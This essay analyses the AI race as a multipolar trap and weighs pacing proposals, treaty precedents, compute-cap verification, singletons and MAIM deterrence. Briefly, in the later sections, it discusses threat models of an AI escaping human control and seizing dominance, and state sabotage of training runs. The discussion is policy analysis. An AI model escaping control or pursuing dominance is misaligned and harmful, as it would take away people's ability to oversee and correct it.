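Some uses of the metaphor imply that the race has needs of its own, as when someone says Moloch demands more data centres. Elster objected to this kind of explanation in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), where he criticised Marxists who explained events by saying they served the interests of capital. Such explanations, he wrote, "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

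One of the claims he had in mind was that capitalists keep some workers unemployed to hold down wages. To do this, each employer would have to stop hiring while an extra worker would still bring in more than they cost. The employer would lose that profit, and most of the benefit of lower wages would go to rival firms. Each employer therefore has a reason to keep hiring, even if unemployment would suit employers as a group. Similarly, saying that the AI race needs data centres explains nothing unless we also say why each company's managers sign the contracts.

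Alexander can answer this objection better than the Marxists could. Elster used game theory to show that what suits a group may not suit its members, and Alexander's essay is largely about that conflict. The explanations Elster attacked also relied on a benefit to somebody, such as the capitalist class. But a multipolar trap leaves all its members worse off, so only each member's own reasons for acting can explain why it lasts.

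G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, replied to Elster that an institution's benefit to a group could explain why the institution exists, if someone filled in the missing steps. People might create it on purpose, or something like natural selection might preserve it. Jackson (2002), in *Functional explanation in economics*, describes an intermediate case in which nobody plans an arrangement but people keep it once they notice that it is useful. An AI company might notice that a rushed release sells well, and then make a habit of rushing releases.

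Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction among explanations of unplanned order. Curren (1987), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, credits Edna Ullmann-Margalit with separating "aggregate" explanations, which add up the actions of many people, from "functional-evolutionary" ones, which rely on selection. These correspond roughly to the incentive effect and the selection effect. Frontier AI companies rarely fail, so an explanation of their behaviour has to rely mainly on what their leaders fear or want.

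An explanation can be useful without identifying anyone's motives. Violent crime fell sharply in the United States during the 1990s. If researchers found that it fell because there were fewer young men, that would be a discovery even if they learned nothing about the criminals' motives. Similarly, if AI races sped up with every new company, that would be worth knowing whatever the companies' motives. But someone choosing between a treaty and a new chief executive needs to know why the companies are racing.

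### Does it excuse people?

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that real sweatshop owners may pay low wages because they don't care much about their workers, not because competition forces them to. In that case, the wages reflect what the owners want, and blaming Moloch excuses people who could have chosen differently.

People also make sacrifices that don't help them compete. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* quotes one of PayPal's founders, who recalled that many of the company's staff worked 100 hours a week to beat Elon Musk's company X.com. He said this was no doubt counterproductive. In early 2000, when both companies feared a financial crash, they agreed to merge. Mowshowitz suspects that people usually give up what they value so that others will notice the sacrifice, though he admits he hasn't justified this claim. If he is right, a company that skips safety tests may be trying to look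 serious about winning, even if skipping them gains it very little.

However, even an honest belief in a trap is a poor excuse, because if stopping alone achieves little, people can and should ask for rules that bind everyone. In *Competition Is Not an Excuse*, Freese (2026) writes that "somebody else will do it if I don't" is "almost the textbook reason" for having such rules. Freese adds that markets already operate inside rules, and that nobody should expect companies to solve the problem by each developing a better character while billions of dollars are at stake.

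A leader who blames competitors for the race but opposes every rule that would restrain them is using the trap as an excuse, though opposing one badly written rule doesn't prove this. The metaphor can also help rivals negotiate, since they may blame each other less if they blame Moloch. *Meditations on Mot* accepts that this is an improvement but warns that the metaphor may also lead people to look for a single enemy to kill.

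### Can belief in the trap create it?

*What if we just didn't build AGI* says that "assuming impossibility is self-fulfilling," in reply to people who think someone would always cheat on an agreement. Case B, the stag hunt described earlier, shows how this could happen. If a company thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival will pace, it expects 28.5 from pacing and 28 from racing, so it paces. Suppose its leaders then read that nobody can stop the race, and lower their estimate to 50 percent. They now expect 23.75 from pacing and 25 from racing, so they race. If the rival's leaders have read the same thing, they race too, which makes the claim seem true.

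In a prisoner's dilemma, this belief wouldn't change a company's choice, because racing is the better option whatever its rival does. But it could still discourage people from setting up penalties that would make pacing the better option. Grace collected reasons that people worried about AI had given for not trying to slow it down. Some said that slowing it would gain only a few years, or that convincing AI professors of the danger was practically impossible. Another reason was that calling for slower progress meant "defecting" against friends who were building AI, which treats restraint as the uncooperative choice.

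Altman's 2015 email to Musk may be an example of a self-fulfilling belief, since the company they later founded became a serious rival to Google.

The charge that the metaphor only renames the race is fair against people who say that nobody can stop it. Talk of an ancient god probably makes it easier to forget that Alexander argues only that nobody can stop the race alone. His argument is a reason to look for partners, and the employees who signed the July statement used it that way when they asked for government help with a slowdown that they thought no company would start by itself.

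### Five tests

The strength of each of these charges depends on whether the conditions for a trap hold. The table gives five ways to check, and what to expect from each if the main cause of the race is a trap, the leaders' ambition or ideology, or pressure from investors.

| Test | If it is a trap | If it is ambition or ideology | If it is investor pressure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
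| Do the parties dislike the outcome? | Yes | Only if they are losing | Leaders may, but investors don't | Many employees and several leaders dislike the speed; Zuckerberg doesn't seem to |
| Would each slow down if its rivals verifiably did? | Yes | Only if it stayed ahead | Only if investors and suppliers could wait for their money | Untested; several leaders favour a slower pace, but Meta refuses to coordinate |
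| Does a company with a lead spend it on safety? | Yes | No, it extends the lead | No, it uses the lead to sell more | Sometimes: OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4's safety, and Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks |
| Did it join a race or start one? | It joined because staying out would have cost it | It started one, or joined by choice | It joined because investors saw a chance to profit | ChatGPT made Google hurry; the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose to enter |
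| Is unilateral restraint punished? | Yes, rivals take customers and staff | Not necessarily | Yes, its shares fall or it can't raise money | Not noticeably for pauses of a few weeks; nobody has tried a long one |

Leaders' statements are the weakest evidence, since they risk little by making them, but some are more informative than others. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Semafor, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that "it may be a good thing" if AI progress is slower. They were discussing shortages of memory chips and a decline in open research, which slow many companies at once. A leader who wanted speed for its own sake would have no reason to welcome such a slowdown, though a company as rich as Google may suffer less from shortages than its rivals.

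Hassabis has also come close to answering the second test directly. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reports that Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him at Davos whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause. He said, "I think so." Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in July he proposed a watchdog that would test the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but once the tests had proved effective, a model from any country would have to pass them before its maker could sell it in the United States.

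Both of Hassabis's answers are consistent with a trap, but neither required Google to give anything up at the time. He had also refused to sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause, objecting, as someone in a trap would, that only the signatories would stop and nobody could monitor the rest. But he also thought a very long moratorium could backfire, because chips would keep improving and almost anyone might be able to build powerful AI when it ended. That objection would remain even if every company stopped, so his answer at Davos may apply only to a short pause.

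How a company uses a lead is better evidence because it costs money. It is also the best way to tell whether a company is trapped or ambitious. But AI companies seldom lead by more than a few months, and an ambitious company that feared an accident might also spend some of that time on safety. Whether a company started the race matters more for judging its responsibility than for explaining its present choices.

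Checking whether a lab is penalized for restraint doesn't by itself distinguish a trap from investor pressure, because both would produce a penalty. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its delay, which suggests there may have been no penalty.

The results also differ between companies. Google's case comes closest to a trap, because it hurried only after ChatGPT came out. The early history of OpenAI and xAI fits ambition better than a trap. Meta fails the first two tests, judging by its leader's account.

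### When the name is useful

The idea of a trap is most informative when applied to a particular decision. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone and blamed its rivals. If that was the real reason, Anthropic should be willing to make the promise again once its rivals accept an enforceable version of it, and a refusal would show that the explanation was wrong.

"Market competition" is often a better description than "Moloch." Hassabis told Fortune in *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will." A company that replaces its own products before a rival does may simply be giving customers something better. This competition becomes a trap only if the companies also give up something they would all prefer to keep, such as time for safety tests.

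Even the word "trap" can mislead. According to Quartz, Amodei has used it to describe the trillions of dollars at stake in AI. A prize that large is a temptation, and someone who wanted it badly enough would pursue it even without rivals.

Sometimes an individual's choices explain more than the Moloch metaphor does, as with Musk's attempt to take control of OpenAI in 2017. A different co-founder facing the same competition might have accepted less control.

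## Can rivals bind themselves to slow down together?

Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to do the same. Such a pause would require an agreement that each company still wanted to keep after the others had signed.

In Case A, the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company gains 32.5 by racing while its rival paces. An agreement that removes this gain needs four things:

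- a measurable limit, because nobody can prove that a rival broke a promise to be careful
- verification, so that members can find out whether the others are keeping to the limit
- a penalty for breach that outweighs the gain from cheating
- coverage of everyone who could overtake the members while they hold back

The less likely inspectors are to catch a breach, the larger the penalty has to be. If they caught only 10 percent of breaches, the penalty would have to exceed 325. The prize is worth 100, so a company that won it by cheating couldn't pay the penalty. In a stag hunt, members can do without the penalty but still need the rest.

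### One treaty that held and one that didn't

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, was thinning badly over Antarctica. The main cause was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later to phase them out.

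Under the Montreal Protocol, each government reports every year how much of the controlled substances it produces, imports and exports. Members agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join. The treaty took effect only after countries responsible for at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no early member had to make the cuts alone. Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from the early 1990s, money to help them switch. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and they have phased out about 99 percent of the substances the treaty controls.

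In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Scientists used air measurements to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much worse. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but set up no inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.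 Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

The two treaties differed in how easily a country could hide a breach and how much it could gain from one. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and anyone with the right instruments can measure the gases in the air. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and American officials estimated that the United States would benefit from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. A laboratory that makes germ weapons can look like any other, and Soviet leaders thought the weapons would give them a military advantage. They also doubted that their rivals were keeping the rules. President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet one, later wrote that he and his colleagues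 hadn't believed he had.

AI has something in common with each case. A large data centre is at least as easy to find as a CFC factory, but an outside observer can't tell whether its chips are serving customers or training a dangerous model. An AI agreement must therefore include a way to see how the chips are being used, and preferably leave the companies with products they can sell.

### Who could enforce a slowdown?

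Companies could start with conditional promises, each agreeing to slow down once named rivals do the same. Such a promise is easy to make because nobody has to act until enough others have joined, as with the Montreal Protocol. It suits a stag hunt but is too weak for a prisoner's dilemma, because the only penalty for cheating is that the others start racing again, perhaps after the cheat has already won. The companies could also argue endlessly about whether the condition had been met.

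A national law could do more, because it would cover every company in the country, including any that refused to sign, and a government can demand records and punish false ones. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the United States should go beyond the disclosure laws that Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois. It proposed rules like those for aircraft. Approved outsiders would test each powerful model for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed.

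Blocking a model is a more serious penalty than most fines because it takes away what the company broke the rule to get. California's law allows a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Lawsuits are another kind of penalty, but they come after the harm. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for carelessness even when they have followed every safety rule, and he wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He doesn't think liability is enough by itself. Mowshowitz agrees with him on liability and state laws.

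No court can fine a country that breaks a treaty, so the other members have to punish it themselves, for example by refusing to trade with it. Amodei has proposed several levels of international agreement, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent. The comparison works only if the two sides can measure AI progress about as well as they could count missiles.

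### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators can verify what a company is doing but don't set limits on it, so their work helps only if someone has decided what those limits should be.

Amodei likens evaluators at AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In reply, Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a problem at an AI company can usually do little more than publish the finding or leave. That could hurt a company that attracts staff and customers with its reputation for safety, but it would matter less to a company without one.

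### Waiting periods

Amodei's November proposal would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after building a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic's own experiment is a version with a 14-day wait.

A company would keep doing research during the wait, using its previous model. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company would do in 60 days what would have taken 30 with the new model, so it would lose 30 days. Over five generations, it would lose 150. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how repeated waits can delay a distant milestone by more than the length of one wait and still fall far short of stopping progress.

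The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects using its model of AI progress. The figures below come from Lifland (1 December), except for the last row, which is a rough estimate from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). An "intelligence explosion" is very fast progress driven by recursive self-improvement.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
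| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Capability research limited to 15 percent of computing power | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

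Lifland's figures are the midpoints of wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. The estimate for the pretraining delay is low because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It also measures only lost speed, while Anthropic wanted the six weeks for work on security and alignment.

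Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their results don't independently confirm Lifland's because both analyses used the AI Futures Project's model. If the model is wrong about how much AI speeds up AI research, both sets of estimates are wrong.

By these estimates, a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year, less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. To provide that much, the agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably or combine it with another measure.

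### Caps on computing power

A cap would limit the share of its computing power that a company could use to make AI more capable. In an example by Larsen and Dean, the share used for capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The company could therefore sell more of its existing models while it slowed work on the next ones, which is the closest equivalent AI companies have to the chemical industry's substitutes.

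*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), on the proposal's website, explains how to check such a cap. The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and what data and code it used. People and AI models would then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish the totals and describe about 30 projects that it says don't improve capabilities. These would be chosen at random, with projects that use more computing power more likely to be picked. An outside auditor would check the report.

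The random sample could be a strong deterrent. If 5 percent of the computing power in that category is going to capability research, a sample of 30 projects has about a 79 percent chance of including at least one that is mislabelled, and two independent samples have a 95 percent chance. But the auditor has to recognise the project as mislabelled, which can be hard because much safety research also makes models more useful.

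Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with further checks. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 15 percent might actually be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the cap allows. Dean and Larsen would first put the reports under California's AI law, then move them somewhere with greater liability, such as companies' financial disclosures, which would give executives a personal reason to make sure the numbers were true.

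An earlier proposal from the same group avoids the difficulty of defining safety research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for everything else. A company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent. It could still use that share for capability research, but its rivals would get the results.

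Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can take computing power for safety research from customers or from capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, taking it from customers and doing most of the safety work early lowers the risk to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. In the scenarios Gan tested, also cutting capability research lowered the risk by less than one further percentage point. This is evidence against slowing down for its own sake, but the result depends on how productive safety research is, and a 51 percent chance of catastrophe would still be a strong reason to slow down.

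In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (writing as elifland and romeo, 2026) rate the compute cap as about as good as a long deployment lag, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more lasting benefits.

### Approval based on a safety case

A safety case is a company's argument, with evidence, that a model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. Under this approach, auditors who found the argument unconvincing could make the company stop until it had dealt with their concerns. In principle this is the most sensible rule, since it restrains companies only when there is danger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought that a limit on risk was probably the ideal system, though it would take longer to prepare. Their example was a limit of 1 percent existential risk a month, which would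 add up to about 11 percent in a year.

Rivals who want to slow down together have difficulty measuring the risk. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, distinguishes the ability to judge danger from the ability to hold back development. Approval based on a safety case requires both, but a cap on computing power can work even if nobody can say how dangerous the next model will be.

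The AI Futures Project now argues against relying on safety cases. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgment while companies pressed them for approval, and they would probably approve dangerous models. Westover also thinks that companies might slow down too late, and that rivals have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later. A cap or a waiting period starts on a known date, so everyone can see whether the company has kept its promise.

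Safety cases can still be useful alongside a cap. A company that has to write one may find a fault it had missed, and auditors can reject a bad argument even if they can't be sure that a good one is right.

### What competition law allows

American antitrust law bans competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Companies that agreed to delay their models could face criminal charges, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

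Rivals that agree to slow down may break antitrust law even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose rules stopped members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work, but the court rejected this defence because it treated competition itself as the problem. AI companies that defended a slowdown by saying competition makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

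Companies have several ways around the antitrust problem. A company can slow down by itself, and rivals can lobby together for a law that binds them all. Courts are generally more tolerant of shared technical standards than of limits on output. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can approve voluntary agreements between competitors, which gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. Amodei says that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and needs government support.

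Any antitrust exemption should be narrow, because companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices. A cap that moves computing power to customers would probably be easier to defend than a pact to delay releases, since customers could buy more computing power while the cap was in force.

### Staying outside and hiding inside

American law could force Meta to join a slowdown whether or not its leaders agreed, but it couldn't bind Chinese companies. Suppose American companies have a six-month lead and slow to half speed while a Chinese rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after a year. By then the American companies are six months behind where they would otherwise have been, a delay equal to their original lead.

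The delay could be longer if the rival depended partly on American progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that China does, because its companies train models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods. If the rival slowed to three quarters of full speed, it would need two years to catch up, and the American companies would gain a year's delay. Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down, but considers the possibility that China could pool its chips while American companies couldn't, or that export controls might fail.

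A company could also sign an agreement and hide some of its work. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies that use someone else's computing power or classify capability research as something else. Records from chip makers and cloud providers would help detect the first, since a company would have to hide its purchases as well as its research. Employees could help expose both, because they can resign and speak to a journalist, especially if the law protects them. The Soviet weapons programme stayed secret for years, but in a state that severely punished people who talked.

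### Three declarations

On 29 September President Donald Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and make sure that the models don't hack other systems. They also agreed to have an internal team check these controls, to hire "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and to have an independent board committee oversee it all (Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026)).

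Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies had already adopted several of the practices. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Those meetings could eventually produce a measurable limit.

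For now, even the promise about auditors is vague. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not say who is qualified or what counts as independent. A company could have its controls assessed by the firm that designed them, or keep the biggest risks out of the assessment. The objection is sound, even though Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

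On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

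| | Measurable limit | Verification | Penalty | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None on speed | Outside auditors, with no rules on who qualifies | None beyond embarrassment | Six American companies |
| Paris Call | No common limit on risk | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None announced | Six countries and ten companies, without the United States, China, Google or Meta |
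| UN appeal | Still to negotiate | Independent oversight, if countries agree | Still to negotiate | Potentially every country, but it binds none yet |

None of the three would change a company's choice in Case A. They might help in a stag hunt, where shared alerts and regular meetings could make each company more confident that the others would slow down too. The Montreal Protocol also grew out of a weaker agreement, the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries promised to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. They added limits in the Protocol two years later.

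### Slow down, or stop and negotiate?

Amodei wants to slow AI down without pausing it. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. A six-month lead wouldn't provide even an extra year or two, unless an American slowdown also slowed China.

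They also disagree about whether a pause would help produce an agreement. Lifland expects it to show China that the United States is serious, and a government that has stopped is more believable than one that promises to stop later. But a government that pauses first has already given its rival much of what the rival would ask for in talks, so the rival may prefer to wait. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. Nixon's experience suggests that the other side may also not believe the work has stopped. A pause would be a better signal if outsiders could verify it and it had a fixed length, after which the United States would decide whether China's response justified extending the pause.

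If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Westover's version of this plan includes sabotage. The United States would then be relying on its lead instead of an agreement.

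## Would a single winner end the trap?

A country that relied on its lead instead of an agreement would be trying to win the race. Some people think winning is the only permanent way out of the trap, because a power nobody can challenge no longer has to sacrifice anything to keep up. Alexander's essay on Moloch ends with a hopeful version of this idea.

### The gardener

Governments can stop fish farmers from polluting a lake, but the people in them compete for votes, jobs and promotion, so governments fall into traps of their own. Alexander thought a monarch could in principle do better. He called a monarch an "unincentivized incentivizer", someone who has already won every competition and can therefore set rules for everyone else. But everyone then depends on one person's whims, and Alexander admitted the person might be another Stalin.

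He then considered a society that walls itself off. Suppose a country bans bioweapons research, refuses to build advanced AI and makes its markets serve its people, while other countries do none of this. Sooner or later their armies, goods, ideas or diseases get in. The country can let them overwhelm it, copy its competitors, or spend more and more of its wealth on keeping them out.

Alexander concluded that human values would be safe only under a "Gardener over the entire universe", which would have no outside competitors. He thought superintelligence made this possible, because recursive self-improvement might put one system so far ahead that it could permanently suppress all competition. That system could protect human values if it shared them, but he expected disaster if several systems reached that point together.

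The argument about walls is convincing, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that a rule against a dangerous practice has to bind everyone who could win by breaking it. One mind doesn't have to make all the rules. The Montreal Protocol, for example, binds every member of the United Nations without a world ruler.

Alexander also had some faith that kindness can survive competition, though he couldn't explain how. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* suggests that it may survive partly because free and tolerant societies attract people. For example, many European scientists, including Germans, worked on the atomic bomb for the Allies rather than the Nazis. That advantage may shrink if AI systems do most of the research, because governments won't need to attract as many scientists.

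### Bostrom's singleton

The general term for a power without rivals is a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxes and the division of territory.

A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop. Bostrom also includes a moral code, if its followers favoured each other so reliably that everyone else found it worthwhile to join. People might hardly notice some singletons, such as a machine that kept the peace and left everything else to them.

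Any of these could end an arms race. Alexander's gardener is a more ambitious kind of singleton, because it also decides what the world should be like. Someone can accept that the world needs a power to keep the peace without wanting that power to make this decision too.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the growth of political units from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. This trend is weak evidence that nations will unite under a world government, because people often united against a common enemy and a world government would have none. The number of countries has also risen, with United Nations membership growing from 51 in 1945 to 193 today.

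### Racing to end the race

Anyone who believes that the winner will end all competition has a strong reason to race. A developer can neglect safety, break promises and push its rivals to move faster, and still believe that it will put everything right after it wins.

Eliezer Yudkowsky now argues for a treaty, but he once hoped somebody would use AI for a "pivotal act", a single step that prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example was burning all the advanced computer chips, though he said he didn't advocate it. Carlsmith asks what else a group with that much power could do.

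Several developers who reason this way can create the trap they hope to end. Suppose there are five equally strong developers. Each thinks the future has a 90 percent chance of going well if it wins, and a 20 percent chance if anyone else does. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it expects the race to end well with a probability of

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%

A developer that drops out expects a 20 percent chance of things going well, so all five stay in. They would all prefer a joint arrangement with a 50 percent chance, but none can bring it about by dropping out. These numbers are invented and don't account for accidents that haste might cause.

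A race also becomes more dangerous when developers believe that victory will be permanent. If they think a rival would rule them forever, they have more reason to fear its success, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers who fear a rival's success more take fewer precautions.

The eventual ruler might not be any of the competitors. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with superintelligence could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but an AI that escaped control could take that place instead.

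In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that racing governments would accept at least a 10 percent risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. They contrast this with Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

### Does a ruler escape competition?

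Several readers of Alexander's essay objected that real monarchs have always had to compete for power. They need generals to command the army and officials to carry out orders, any of whom might support a rival. One reader recommended a 2011 book by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith. *The Dictator's Handbook* argues that dictators and elected leaders differ mainly in how many supporters they have to satisfy. A dictator who depends on a few generals can buy their loyalty with money that could have paid for schools. A rival who promises the generals more can force the dictator to raise the bribe.

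AI could make Alexander's description more accurate. A ruler with robot soldiers and AI officials would no longer have to please generals. But soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials who delay or leak orders, have often been the last protection against a tyrant. A ruler who didn't need them would also be free to mistreat everyone else.

A large lead doesn't automatically produce a singleton either. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, but the United States never launched them. Superintelligence might let a leader disarm its rivals with less bloodshed. If it doesn't, the leaders most likely to turn a temporary lead into permanent rule are those most willing to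 attack, and they may rule badly.

### Would rivals let anyone win?

Hendrycks and colleagues think other states would try to stop one of them from winning. A state that built superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate the other states. Either way, its rivals would have good reason to sabotage the project, and the fear of sabotage could deter states from trying to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation.

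A rival would begin by spying. It could then pressure an insider to tamper with the model, or have hackers quietly sabotage its training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant, and as a last resort bomb the building. Putting the data centre underground would protect it from missiles, but construction could take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike before it opened.

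MAIM is attractive partly because it needs no treaty. To keep it stable, though, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments make clear how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of these sites to prevent false alarms.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that such a standoff would slow both sides down. But they warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large project even now.

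Tan explains why deterrence is harder here than with nuclear weapons. In his model, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least

*V\** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of the strike. Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is close to zero. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of success needs a prize worth about 11, but one with a 10 percent chance needs a prize worth 900. Countries that hide their missiles in submarines keep *π* low, so neither side attacks.

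Tan assumes that the loser of a race to AGI could not retaliate, because the winner would dominate it in every field. Saboteurs would therefore have to stop every attempt before it succeeded. With an independent 80 percent chance of stopping each of five attempts, they would stop all five only about a third of the time.

They would also have to decide when to act. Companies already use AI to speed up AI research, and no obvious line separates that from an attempt to take over the world. A government that attacked early would start a conflict over ordinary business, but if it waited for proof, it might be too late. Even if MAIM worked, it would stop a benevolent gardener as well as a tyrant, and states would continue to compete in every way that didn't provoke an attack.

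### Whose values would the gardener hold?

Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. If an AI had all of them except a dislike of boredom, for example, it might fill the future with one perfect experience, repeated forever. Carlsmith replies that some of his friends would be happy with such a future, so by Yudkowsky's standard, putting them in charge would be about as bad as putting a paperclip-maximizing AI in charge.

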